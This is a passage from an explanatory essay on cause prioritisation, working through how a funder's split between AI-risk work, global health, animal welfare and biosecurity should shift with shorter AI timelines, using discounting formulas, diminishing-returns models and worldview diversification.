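The last column assumes that the alternative takes effect at once and so loses no value. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because a best option is often several times better than the runner-up. On the November numbers, it has to be three to five times better to stay ahead. Those numbers leave out a deliberate slowdown, so a funder that expects one should put the book's share higher.

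### Five kinds of work

The table below applies the formula to five kinds of work, two of which have a fast and a slow version. The last column shows how a project's value changes when the hazard rises from 5% to 25% a year. The payoff dates and the assumptions about what survives are illustrative guesses.

| Work | When it pays off | What arrival does to the benefit | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
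| Bed nets | Years 1 to 3 | Half survives | −17% |
| Farm-animal campaign | Years 3 to 7 | Half survives | −29% |
| Cultivated-meat research | Year 10 | None survives, because AI redoes the research | −91% |
| Biosecurity, fast | Year 2 | None survives, but the shorter timeline doubles the yearly risk beforehand | +25% |
| Biosecurity, slow | Year 10 | As for fast biosecurity | −81% |
| AI safety fellowship | Ready in year 1 | Useful only if AI arrives later, within 30 years | +2% |
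| AI safety outreach to students | Ready in year 5 | As for the fellowship | −58% |

Bed nets treated with insecticide last about three years, so most of what they do happens soon. A shorter timeline would reduce their value by 36% if none of their later benefit survived AI's arrival, and by 3% if nine tenths did. Survival near the upper end looks more realistic, because a net that prevents a child's death gives that child decades of life, which are lost only if AI kills people or wrecks the world they live in.

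AI may well solve malaria eventually, and no industry profits from the disease, so none would use AI to defend it. But bed nets would keep saving lives until a cure reached the people who need it. Mousa (2026), in *Coefficient Giving RFP*, a call for grant proposals, considers a future in which AI compresses decades of biomedical progress into a few years. Regulatory approval and distribution would then delay new treatments, especially for the global poor. AI might also speed up the design of molecules far more than it speeds up laboratory work, clinical trials or manufacturing.

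By contrast, Mousa names clinical-trial sites and regulatory capacity in poorer countries as health investments that take a long time to build and would matter more if AI produced many more candidate drugs. Such projects do most of their good after AI arrives, provided they are ready by then. A health funder therefore learns little from asking what short timelines mean for "global health" as a whole. AI could also reduce poverty or worsen it. Explosive growth might make ending poverty technically possible without guaranteeing that the poor get a share, or AI might automate the remote services that poor countries export and bring factories back to rich ones.

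Farm-animal campaigns typically press companies or governments to drop a harmful practice, and improvements follow over several years. It's far from clear that AI would end these practices. An AI that faithfully served most people's present wishes would serve people who mostly buy factory-farmed meat. Producers will have AI too, and could use it to make intensive farming cheaper and larger. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a forum post, asks whether current health and animal projects would survive the arrival of transformative AI. One commenter on the post notes that foie gras and bullfighting remain legal in many places and fears that AI will lock in the same indifference to animals. If that is right, and if campaigns today can shift the values that AI ends up serving, some of their benefit grows when transformative AI arrives. The same commenter thinks changing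 society's attitudes is now too slow and would approach AI developers directly.

Another commenter on that post estimated that electrical stunning for farmed shrimp, which spares them a slower death, would keep half of its cost-effectiveness if the world were certain to end in ten years. The estimate assumes a bell curve for how much sooner farms adopt the equipment, so the half is more a modelling choice than a finding. Halving the cost-effectiveness hardly affects the commenter's ranking, which puts stunning at 64,300 times the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities (ignoring the charities' own effects on animals). With a gap that wide, a funder's decision will depend far more on how much they think a shrimp's suffering counts than on their timeline.

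Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells without an animal, is the clearest case of work that AI could take over. Research begun now might need ten years to produce meat at a competitive price, and an AI that is better than human experts could redo it in a fraction of the time. Investors would then have a proven design and far more money, and could build many plants at once, perhaps within a couple of years. This weakens an argument once stressed by people who doubt that AI would end factory farming, which is that the plants would take years to build. Legal permission and people's willingness to eat the product are firmer obstacles, so a funder with short timelines should prefer work on those to work on the cells. Very cheap cultivated meat might change the culture by itself, but nobody can be confident that it would.

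In biosecurity, AI makes the problem worse before it makes it better. Restricting sales of the ingredients for biological weapons is moderately valuable while would-be attackers mainly lack knowledge. If AI supplies that knowledge, getting the ingredients becomes the main obstacle, and the restrictions become much more valuable. A project that produces its benefits in year 2 loses 38% of its value to the higher hazard, so AI has to raise the yearly biological risk by only 60% to make up the loss. For a project that produces its benefits in year 10, the risk would have to rise almost elevenfold.

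That gap favours some kinds of biosecurity work over others. A commenter on the same forum post would move away from field-building and the wide adoption of air filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light, and towards early warning of pandemics and plans for scaling up protection once an outbreak begins. However, if transformative AI brings defences strong enough to end the danger, longer timelines mean more years of exposure before it arrives, but also more years to put protections in place.

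AI safety field-building turns the formula around, since it does most of its good at the arrival. A programme that takes *L* years to produce useful people, whose work stays relevant until year *T*, helps only if AI arrives in between. The chance of that is

*S*(*L*) − *S*(*T*).

With *T* set at 30 years, a fellowship that is ready in one year has a 74% chance of being in time and still relevant at the 5% hazard, 86% at 10%, and 75% at 25%. A shorter timeline helps at first, because the work is less likely to go stale before anybody needs it, but beyond some point it hurts, because AI is more likely to arrive before the work is ready. For student outreach that takes five years, the chances are 56%, 55% and 24%.

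Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reaches a similar view without the arithmetic. It rates three kinds of work as much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045: outreach to high-school and college students, backing candidates for junior political offices, who need years to rise, and building up AI safety research in China. It rates detailed plans that use techniques available today highest under short timelines. AI work can therefore lose value when timelines shorten, and a funder that responds by giving more to slow AI programmes may be moving money in the wrong direction.

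### Whether short timelines make other causes useless

Some people in effective altruism go further and conclude that a coming AI revolution makes work in other causes useless or nearly so. They argue that AI will either solve the other problems, if it shares human aims, or kill everyone, if it doesn't. They also argue that either way, AI will change the world so much that today's plans will be obsolete, so it is better to save resources and wait.

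In the formula, each argument concerns *a*(*t*), the benefit after AI arrives, and leaves *b*(*t*), the benefit before then, unchanged. Even at a hazard of 25% a year, a project that pays off in two years keeps 56% of its value if none of its benefit survives AI's arrival. If AI does end factory farming in five years, animals will still live on factory farms until then.

Anyone who claims that aligned AI will solve everything also has to explain how. Success in most causes depends on several conditions: somebody has to invent a solution, make it affordable, overcome legal barriers, and persuade people to use it. If three of these conditions are independent and AI has a 70% chance of meeting each, it has only a 34% chance of meeting all three. Good treatments for HIV already exist, but political decisions in the United States still removed much of the money and infrastructure for delivering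 them. So a funder can ask of each project how many separate things must go right, whether AI is good at them, and whether opponents will also use AI.

The argument that AI will solve everything weakens the case for research more than the case for advocacy, but it doesn't affect all research equally. Finding out how many farmed chickens have sores on their feet requires looking at chickens, and for some time it may be cheaper to send a person than to fit every shed with sensors. The argument also proves too much, because a funder could use it to drop AI safety work on the grounds that AI will solve those problems too.

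The risk of extinction from AI reduces the value of other work, but doesn't make it useless unless extinction is almost certain. A nuclear war would also make most other work pointless, yet few people conclude that everybody should work on preventing one. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI (Ord has since adjusted the figures slightly). That hundredfold difference is a very good reason to spend more on AI, but a 10% chance of catastrophe takes only about 10% off the later value of other work. Some catastrophes would also leave victims alive, for example under a permanent dictatorship or in a vastly larger factory-farming industry, and work that makes those outcomes less likely becomes more valuable.

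The case for waiting until AI's effects are clearer is stronger, since plans do go out of date. A large random change will usually harm a plan built around particular companies, laws and officials, much as a random change to a working machine usually breaks it. This weakens the usual reply, that somebody with no idea whether AI will help or hinder a plan should treat the possibilities as cancelling out and carry on. Better replies are that some knowledge lasts (whether chickens can suffer won't depend on who wins the AI race) and that a field which stops work loses its experts, so nobody is left to resume it.

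Plans can also become obsolete under long timelines. In the Forethought essay, Ord imagines transformative AI arriving in 2035, two presidential terms after the current one, possibly from companies that don't lead today and with China ahead in chips. Large language models did not exist nine years before the essay. Ord concludes that people who take long timelines seriously should be less keen on approaches tailored to today's world and more open to ones that wouldn't work yet. A funder that rejects a health project because the world may change should apply the same test to a policy campaign aimed at the present US administration.

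All three arguments rest on two unstated assumptions, that all future value depends on how the arrival of AI goes and that only work labelled "AI" affects how it goes. History gives some reason to doubt the first. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, civilisation back in barbarism, or the world under one government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter throughout.

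The assumption about labels is even weaker. Pathogen surveillance, or evidence about animal minds that ends up in training data, could help the AI transition go well. But it would be a suspicious coincidence if the projects people already favoured were also the *best* ways to help, and nobody has shown that they are.

### Outweighed without being undercut

All of this could be right and a funder might still have to move its money. Even if nothing undercuts a project by making it do less good, another project can outweigh it by doing more good with the same money. Critics of the replies above point out that the main case for prioritising AI was always that AI matters more, and that showing bed nets still work doesn't answer it. They also worry that someone who asks "is my work useless now?" will nearly always find that it isn't, and may never ask whether they could do much more good elsewhere.

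In the imaginary funder's table, global health has the same weight under both timelines, so a shorter timeline doesn't reduce its value. But AI risk still becomes the better use of money once the funder's credence in short timelines passes 50%.

Undercutting lowers the threshold, which is the credence in short timelines at which the two causes are equally valuable. If the health money buys bed nets, which lose 17% of their value under short timelines, the weight of 4 falls to 3.3 in that case and the threshold is 43%. If it pays for a ten-year project that loses 91%, the threshold is 26%, just above the funder's present credence of 25%. The choice of health project moves the threshold by 17 percentage points, which is more than most published forecasts should move the funder's credence.

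Defenders of the other causes concede that undercutting is only part of the question, and say they focused on it because comparing whole causes is too large a task to take on at once. However, they doubt that AI work is always more valuable. A big intervention in factory farming or climate change might do enormous good in an area where AI helps little. AI can also raise the value of other work, such as controlling the ingredients for biological weapons or banning a future farming technology that AI would otherwise make profitable. They also reject a milder rule that AI reduces the value of all other work by a flat 50 to 90%, because the effect varies by project and AI makes some projects more valuable.

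These examples show that the objection has exceptions, but not that it fails in general, because they lack the numbers needed for a comparison. It also seems fair to presume, as the critics do, that a project that looked good before anyone considered AI will not usually look much better afterwards. So a funder that wants to keep its health or animal budget after a large move towards short timelines has to compare that budget with the best available AI work, not just confirm that it still does good.

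### Leverage

Comparing causes in this way requires an estimate of leverage, or how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true. It is common to assume that AI work has the most leverage when timelines are short, because the danger is then greater and fewer people have had time to work on it. Forethought argues that this leaves out half of the calculation. Preventing a takeover by AI is worth

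reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future without a takeover,

and the value of that future may itself depend on when AI arrives. Other work aims to make the future better if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Its worth is

improvement in that future × chance of avoiding a takeover.

The note compares three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two researchers each estimated the chances of clearing four hurdles on the way to a future close to the best possible one, assuming that AI doesn't take over. The table gives both sets of estimates, and the last row shows the product of the four chances.

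| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| Avoiding other global catastrophes | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Enough people in power with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| Reflecting and bargaining well | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| Value of the future (best possible = 1) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

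The 76% entry comes from one researcher's estimates of the risk of extreme concentration of power, meaning that fewer than 20 people control nearly all of the world's resources. For the 2027 scenario, the researcher gave China a 10% chance of gaining a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, with about a 50% risk of such concentration if it did. The researcher gave the United States an 85% chance of gaining that lead, with a 22% risk of a coup if it did. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves 76%.

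The researchers' estimates of the future's value differ by a factor of almost five, but their comparisons between scenarios are much closer. The future is roughly 30% more valuable under 2035 timelines than under 2027 ones on one set of estimates, and roughly 50% more valuable on the other. Early arrival is worse mainly because a sudden leap in AI makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Forethought also estimates that the future is 55 to 90% more valuable under 2035 timelines than under 2045 ones, mainly because authoritarian governments have more influence by 2045. The upper end should be about 75%, because one researcher's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 given in the note.

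Every input here is a judgement. The researchers call many of the numbers "illegible guesses", and say that they could easily have favoured short timelines if they had made the estimates on another day. They first expected that later would be better, until they thought through what later arrival implies for China. The 30 to 50% figure is therefore too weak a reason for a funder to move money. The structure of the calculation is more useful, because it turns a vague preference for urgency into a threshold. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario for the earlier one to offer more leverage. Leverage also has to be multiplied by probability. If that person thinks 2035 is three times as likely as 2027, the threshold rises to between 3.9 and 4.6 points.

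Forethought judges that researchers and policy specialists who already know the field and can start today plausibly meet the lower threshold. Few other people can do useful work at short notice, so each person who can counts for more. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that for direct work this sometimes matters more than the risk that the results come too late.

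For funders, by contrast, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on timelines close to 2035. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the AI safety community will probably have plenty of money, much of it from shares in AI companies, but too few people and organisations able to use it. Eight more years would give new organisations time to grow and new researchers time to train. At its historical growth rate of 10 to 25% a year, the effective altruism community would multiply its resources two- to sixfold in that time. A slower transition might also include a long period in which funders can pay for reliably controlled AI researchers that are about as good as human ones and much easier to hire in large numbers. But governments and other donors will also have had time to take up the problem, so each philanthropic dollar may achieve less.

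People who work on what follows the transition should focus on a still later date, around 2045. Their work matters only if AI does not take over, and Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely if society has had longer to prepare. It is unclear whether they could also improve the future more by then. They would understand the problems better, but they would probably have lost the close ties that many of them now have to leading AI companies, especially if governments or Chinese companies were in charge. Much of this work can't wait until 2045 is near, because some of it takes decades to produce results.

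The note dates from January 2026, and the November forecasts made its 2027 scenario look far more likely to many people. That changes the probabilities but not the leverage, and it means fewer people can act in time. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He considers a plan bad if it assumes there will be time beyond 2027, and equally bad if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

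The imaginary funder's weights rest on a strong assumption that AI-risk work is three times as useful under short timelines as under long ones. That might be true of a researcher's time, but it is harder to believe of 100 million a year if "short" means 2027 and there are too few good organisations to fund. If the weights were 4 and 3 instead of 6 and 2, each extra percentage point of credence in short timelines would add 0.01 to the value of AI-risk work instead of 0.04. AI-risk work would then match global health only if the funder were certain that timelines were short.

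## How far the split between causes should move

The imaginary funder can use a threshold to decide which cause should get its next unit of money, but not how much to move. To set the amount, it can follow the rule Coefficient Giving applies to its own funds and keep moving money until the next unit does as much good in one cause as in the other.

### Equal marginal values

Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic cause prioritization*, explains this rule with a choice between fighting malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and treating childhood cancer in the United States. In 2019 malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while cancer killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries. A year's preventive malaria drugs cost $5 to $6.50 per child. A funder that wants to save children's lives should start with malaria, take the cheapest opportunities first, and turn to cancer only once the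 next dollar spent there would save as many children as it would if spent on malaria. Oehlsen notes that no philanthropic organisation is large enough to reach that point, so even a worthwhile cause may receive no funding.

The best split equalizes marginal value across the causes that get money. If an extra dollar did more good in AI-risk work than in global health, moving a dollar from global health to AI-risk work would improve the split.

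To put numbers on this, the funder has to assume something about how returns diminish. A common choice is isoelastic returns, in which every doubling of spending cuts the marginal value by the same percentage. If a cause has an expected weight *w* and receives an amount *x*, its marginal value is

*w* × *x*^(−η).

The parameter η (eta) measures how fast returns diminish. A doubling of spending cuts the marginal value by 50% when η is 1 (economists call these logarithmic returns), by 29% when η is 0.5, and by 16% when η is 0.25. Write *w* and *x* for the weight and spending of AI-risk work, and *v* and *y* for those of global health. Setting the two marginal values equal gives

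*x*/*y* = (*w*/*v*)^(1/η).

At a credence of 25% in short timelines, the funder's weights are 3 and 4. If η is 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the ratio of spending is (3/4)², or 9 to 16, so the funder should put 36 million into AI-risk work and 64 million into health. The table shows the share for AI-risk work at other values.

| Credence in short timelines | Weights, AI risk and health | η = 1 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.25 |
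|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 and 4 | 43% | 36% | 24% |
| 50% | 4 and 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 5 and 4 | 56% | 61% | 71% |

When the credence rises from 25% to 75%, the share rises by 13 percentage points if η is 1 and by 47 points if η is 0.25. As η approaches zero, the funder moves towards putting the whole budget into one cause. Two advisers who agree about timelines and the importance of each cause could therefore still disagree about whether to move an eighth of the budget or nearly half. Much of the dispute over whether to go "all in" on AI or make a modest shift is about how quickly good opportunities run out.

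The size of the shift also depends on the weights. Weights of 4 and 3 for AI-risk work would suit a world where few organisations could use the money before 2027. With those weights and an η of 0.5, the same rise in credence moves the share by 7 points instead of 25.

Most revisions are also much smaller than that. Once the funder allowed for noise, METR's report raised their credence from 25% to 36%. That justifies moving about 3 million of the 100 million if η is 1, 6.5 million if it is 0.5, and 11 million if it is 0.25.

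The funder loses little by leaving the split unchanged. Near the best split, the two causes have almost the same marginal value, so moving a unit from one to the other gains almost nothing. Ignoring the rise to 36% would waste the equivalent of 0.4% of the budget at an η of 0.5. Even ignoring a rise from 25% to 75% would waste only 3%, 6% or 11.5% of it, depending on which of the three values of η is right. Moving money is worthwhile only if it costs less than the loss it avoids.

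### Estimating how fast returns diminish

The best-grounded estimate of η comes from global health. In *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework*, Favaloro and Berger (2021) modelled GiveWell's opportunities with an η of 0.375, which means that doubling spending cuts the value of an extra dollar by 23%. They expected returns to fall faster in research and advocacy, which depend more on people, and used logarithmic returns as a starting assumption there.

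An older guess covers AI risk more directly. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky considered causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, and thought that beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Under isoelastic returns, total value grows with *x*^(1 − η), so 10^(1 − η) = 2 and η is about 0.7. Karnofsky offered this as a rough intuition, and the field of AI safety was much smaller then.

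A funder can estimate η for itself by asking its staff how much more they could spend if they accepted projects half as cost-effective. The forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows why this works. Suppose the amount a funder can spend at or above a given cost-effectiveness follows a power law, so that halving the standard multiplies the amount by 2^α. Then returns are isoelastic, and η = 1/α. If halving the standard doubles the amount staff can spend, η is 1. For η to be as low as GiveWell's 0.375, halving the standard would have to multiply that amount by more than six.

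The power law fails for the first unit spent on a cause, because it implies that this unit is infinitely valuable. The formula therefore gives every cause something. Real first opportunities have a finite value, which is why childhood cancer can get nothing. In the discussion of the post, Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose earlier model supports the logarithmic assumption, adds that where other funders have taken the best opportunities, the remaining ones may all be about equally good. Returns would then diminish more slowly than the field's history suggests.

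η probably differs between the two causes. Suppose the funder's weights describe what a unit does when each cause has 50 million, and that η is 1 for AI-risk work and 0.375 for health. The AI share is then 40% at a credence of 25% and 58% at 75%, about the same as if η were 0.7 in both. The slowly diminishing returns in health don't justify a very large swing, because the quickly diminishing returns in AI-risk work limit it.

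When η differs between causes, the best split also depends on the size of the budget. If the funder's budget rose from 100 million to 400 million while its credence stayed at 75%, AI-risk spending should roughly double, from 58 million to 119 million, but its share of the budget should fall from 58% to 30%. The rest should go to health, where returns diminish more slowly. Favaloro and Berger similarly concluded in 2021 that a larger share should go to GiveWell's charities as resources grew.

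News that raises the weight on AI-risk work also makes people who own stock in AI companies richer, and *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* expects new donations in the billions of dollars. The higher weight increases the share of the budget that should go to AI risk, but the larger total budget reduces it. MacAskill also expects AI labour to become easy to hire in large amounts, which would make returns to AI-risk research diminish more slowly and strengthen the case for a large shift.

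### Small donors and other funders

A donor who gives too little to change any cause's marginal value does the most good by giving everything to the cause where that value is highest, even if the difference is slight. So Karnofsky doesn't recommend that individuals who give $100, or even $100,000, a year spread their money across outlooks.

This stops being true for large enough donors, and how large depends on the field. By Oehlsen's figures, philanthropies and aid agencies spend about $2.5 billion a year on malaria and $10–15 million on lead exposure, although lead kills more people. An extra $10 million would raise malaria spending by 0.4% and, with GiveWell's η, cut its marginal value by about 0.15%. The same amount would nearly double lead spending and, if returns are logarithmic, cut its marginal value by 40 to 50%.

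Returns diminish with the total a field receives from all funders. So the formula describes the best split of the combined total, and each funder should fill the gap between a field's share of that total and what others give it. Suppose other funders give 250 million a year to AI-risk work and 450 million to health, and η is 0.5. The imaginary funder's 100 million brings the combined total to 800 million. At a credence of 25%, AI-risk work should get 36% of that, or 288 million, so the funder should give it the missing 38 million.

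| Others give AI risk / health | Funder's credence | Best total for AI risk | Funder gives AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 / 450 million | 25% | 288 million | 38 million |
| 250 / 450 million | 50% | 400 million | All 100 million |
| 350 / 350 million | 50% | 400 million | 50 million |
| 400 / 300 million | 50% | 400 million | Nothing |

If only this funder changes its mind, it should move far more than the earlier table suggests. If the other funders' giving stays fixed, it should put everything into health at a credence of 17% and everything into AI risk at 38%. It supplies only an eighth of the money, so it can move its whole budget before returns diminish much. The funder should first consider whether the others haven't moved because they know something it doesn't.

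If other funders read the same report and revise in the same way, the funder may need to add little or nothing. In the table's last row, its credence has doubled, but others have already supplied all the money that AI-risk work should get, so the funder should move its 38 million *out*. The right split depends on what others will be giving by the time the funder's grants arrive. MacAskill describes a boom in AI safety, with fellowships growing very fast and some employers offering new researchers around $1 million a year including equity. A funder that responds to the November forecasts as though nobody else had seen them will probably move too much money.

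Large funders' commitments also change what a small donation does. *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger, 2021) reports that Open Philanthropy gave $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations that year and tentatively planned to give $500 million in each of the next two. GiveWell expected to carry about $110 million into 2022 because it couldn't yet spend that money well, so an extra donation would in effect have paid for grants in a later year. Berger still advised other donors to give. But a donor who favours health because its benefits come before transformative AI should check when the charity will spend the money.

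News that improves the outlook for one cause can improve it for others too. Berger argued that if GiveWell found $5 billion of good opportunities where it had expected $500 million, Open Philanthropy should expect to find more elsewhere as well. It should then raise its standards everywhere instead of funding everything GiveWell had found. AI progress may likewise let money do more in both health and AI-risk work, so the funder should move money between them only in response to a change in the ratio of the two weights.

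### Causes that rest on different moral views

The formula depends on how much good one cause does relative to another. For some pairs, that ratio depends almost entirely on moral beliefs. In 2016, Karnofsky compared campaigns to free hens from cages with charities that prevent malaria. The campaigns improved a year of a hen's life for about one cent, and the charities saved a year of human life for about $100. If a hen's year matters as much as a human's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If humans matter 10 to 100 times as much, the campaigns are still 100 to 1,000 times better. If hens don't suffer in a way that matters, the campaigns do no good.

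Diminishing returns make such a choice only slightly less extreme. With weights of 100 to 1 and an η of 0.5, the formula would give hens 10,000 times as much money as people.

Averaging over moral views doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on the unit of measurement, as Karnofsky (2018) shows in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*. Suppose a funder is evenly split between thinking that a chicken's life counts for 1% of a human's and thinking that it counts for nothing. If the funder measures value in human lives, a chicken's life is worth 0.5% of a human's on average, and the money goes to helping chickens. If it measures value in chicken lives, a human life is worth 100 chicken lives on one view and astronomically many on the other, so the average is astronomical and the money goes to helping people.

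Uncertainty about timelines doesn't create this problem, because the funder's weights of 6 and 2 measure the same kind of good whichever year AI arrives. The funder can therefore average them.

Worldview diversification is Karnofsky's response to the moral version. A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, usually a mix of beliefs about facts, morality and how to reason under uncertainty. The funder gives each worldview it finds plausible a substantial share of the budget and spends that share on whatever does the most good by that worldview's standards.

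One argument for this still relies on expected value. Karnofsky imagines ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and assumes that ten times the money achieves twice as much. If an equal share spent on an ordinary worldview does one unit of good, spending the whole budget on the best worldview does 10 units, and dividing it equally does 5 + 9 = 14. The equal-marginal-value rule does better than both, giving the best worldview about 53% of the money for a total of nearly 16 units. Karnofsky concedes that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

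Another argument compares worldviews to people with different values who make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with far more money than the others will spend some of it on each person's most important causes. Since ten times the money achieves only twice as much, the rich person gives up at most about half of what they could have done for their own favourite cause, while everyone else gains far more.

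In its late 2025 explainer, Coefficient Giving puts most weight on the moral argument. It now works with four worldviews: one focused on measurable improvements in people's health and wellbeing, one on global catastrophic risks, one on scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. It generally sets their shares by how credible it finds each worldview overall. It accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard, and it does not claim to have a precise formula.

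Shares set in this way don't change much with timeline news. A forecast that AI will arrive in 2028 instead of 2035 isn't evidence about whether hens matter morally, or whether people alive today have a special claim. It can be a reason to move money within a share, for example from slow AI-safety projects to fast ones, or from research on new drugs to bed nets. It is a reason to move money between shares only if it makes one of the worldviews more credible, which is possible because worldviews include beliefs about facts.

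Very short timelines can also make AI risk a priority under more than one worldview. In the 2018 update, Open Philanthropy allowed that some work on catastrophic risks might be justified by its benefits to people alive today. If AI might kill everyone within a few years, someone who cares only about the present generation has a strong reason to prevent it. MacAskill likewise thinks people don't need to give special weight to the distant future to care about such a fast transition. The funder could then pay for AI-risk work out of the health share, without changing the shares.

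### Fixed shares and changing exchange rates

Fixed shares can also waste money by every worldview's own standards. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, considers a funder that gives each cause the same amount every year, regardless of that year's opportunities. Suppose the funder gives 50 million to AI risk and 50 million to health each year, and a forecast shortens timelines between the first year and the second. The table shows how much good 10 million more or less would do in each cause. AI units and health units measure different things and don't need to be converted into each other.

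| | AI-risk work | Global health |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 AI units | 6 health units |
| Year 2 | 8 AI units | 3 health units |

Holding the shares fixed in both years doesn't fit any consistent set of values. In year 1, the funder passes up 6 health units to keep 2 AI units, which makes sense only if an AI unit is worth at least 3 health units. In year 2, it passes up 8 AI units to keep 3 health units, which makes sense only if an AI unit is worth at most three eighths of a health unit.

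Because of this inconsistency, the funder does less good in both causes than it could with the same money. If it moved 10 million from AI risk to health in year 1, and 10 million back in year 2, AI-risk work would lose 2 units and gain 8, while health would gain 6 and lose 3. Both causes would gain overall, which economists call a Pareto improvement. This is the strongest part of Sempere's case, because even a funder who thinks the two kinds of good can't be compared should want the change.

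The obvious remedy is to let the worldviews trade. The 2018 update had already proposed considering what deals they would make if they were separate agents, such as giving each more money when money is especially valuable to it. It lists "fairness agreements" between worldviews as one input to the split, alongside the credence in each worldview and the total value at stake.

With timelines, the deal between worldviews has to be made before the news comes. Suppose the funder thinks the next forecast is equally likely to produce the conditions in the table's first row or its second. The deal could move 10 million to whichever cause the forecast favours. On average, AI-risk work gains (8 − 2)/2 = 3 units and health gains (6 − 3)/2 = 1.5. Once the forecast is out, one side can only lose by keeping the deal. A single funder that controls both shares can enforce it, but separate donors would have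 to trust each other.

A loan is riskier for the health side than this kind of agreement. The AI side might ask for money now, arguing that the next few years are crucial, and promise to repay it later. If timelines turn out to be short, the health side may never get a repayment it can use. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of that, it should ask for at least two dollars back for each dollar it lends.

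Sempere doubts that trade is the best solution, because the exchange rate would depend on who bargained harder rather than on how much good each cause does. He would prefer the funder to estimate directly how much it values results in each area, and then equalise marginal values across causes and years. He guesses that better estimates would cost Open Philanthropy less than $10 million, against a fortune of tens of billions. Sempere, whose employer produces such estimates, admits that they are well developed only for global health. They are at an early stage for animal welfare and very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future.

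A defender of fixed shares can reply that research can't find an exchange rate that doesn't exist. Someone torn between two moral views may have no settled answer to how many hens are worth one person, and an estimate would only hide that. This reply works fairly well for hens but is much weaker for AI risk and global health, since both can be about saving human lives, and much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is and what money can do about it.

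So a funder could keep fixed shares where the disagreement is moral and use the formula where it is mainly about facts. If the imaginary funder reserved 30 million for animals and split the other 70 million at an η of 0.5, a rise in credence from 25% to 50% would raise funding for AI-risk work from 25 million to 35 million. The animal share would stay the same unless the news also changed what could be done for animals.

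Rigid shares also need an exception for rare opportunities. The 2018 update describes a hypothetical funder for whom cage-free campaigns are 2,500 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. The funder then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million. That is about 1,000 times as good as the usual health grant but less than half as good as the campaigns. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway, because the funder would be giving up only an ordinary opportunity to take a rare one. A brief opportunity to influence AI might also justify an exception, but only if it is exceptional by the standards of AI-risk work. A general belief that timelines are short doesn't make every AI grant exceptional.

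### Dividing AI into several causes

All these calculations treat AI-risk work as a single cause, an approach MacAskill rejects in an October 2025 essay. He wants effective altruism to keep both AI safety and its older causes, and to spread more people and money over neglected questions about the transition to a world with AGI. These include how to stop a small group from using AI to stage a coup, what character AI systems should have, and whether they have welfare or rights. He suggests that perhaps 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on causes outside the traditional list for now, rising to 30% or more.

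MacAskill thinks one more person in a newer area will generally do more good than one more in technical safety, because AI safety already has fellowships, high salaries and a steady supply of recruits, while many of the newer areas have almost none of these.

In the formula, adding a cause can matter as much as a large change in credence. If we ignore what others give, the imaginary funder with 25% credence and an η of 0.5 gives 36 million to a single AI cause. If there is a second AI area that is just as valuable and has its own diminishing returns, each gets about 26 million. AI work as a whole then gets 53% of the budget, more than if the funder's credence had doubled and the list had stayed the same. If the new area is only half as valuable, it gets 8 million and AI work as a whole gets 41%. A funder that argues only about timelines may therefore be neglecting the more important question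 of which causes belong on the list.

The formula assumes that somebody can use the money, but MacAskill's main reservation is that these areas can't yet absorb much. He compares them with AI takeover risk and biosecurity around 2014. He expects that, for a while, some people will do the early research and build organisations, while most pursue other careers and watch for a good time to switch. A funder would need to start well below the formula's allocation and pay for the first organisations.

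MacAskill accepts that much of this work is less valuable if AGI is about three years away. He replies that it still does some good in that case and relatively more if AI comes later or more gradually, and that those futures deserve weight too. Some of the work also stays useful after it is too late to affect whether AI systems share human aims. A funder that supports such areas has less need to move money each time forecasts change. But MacAskill wrote a year before the November 2026 forecasts, and the three-year case he treated as very short is now close to what some leading forecasters expect.

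Some commenters worried about the people who would have to move. Nick Laing pointed out that most large charities are over 50 years old and that ideas often take years to turn into results. He would be cautious about urging people who have built up skills and influence in one cause to leave for another.

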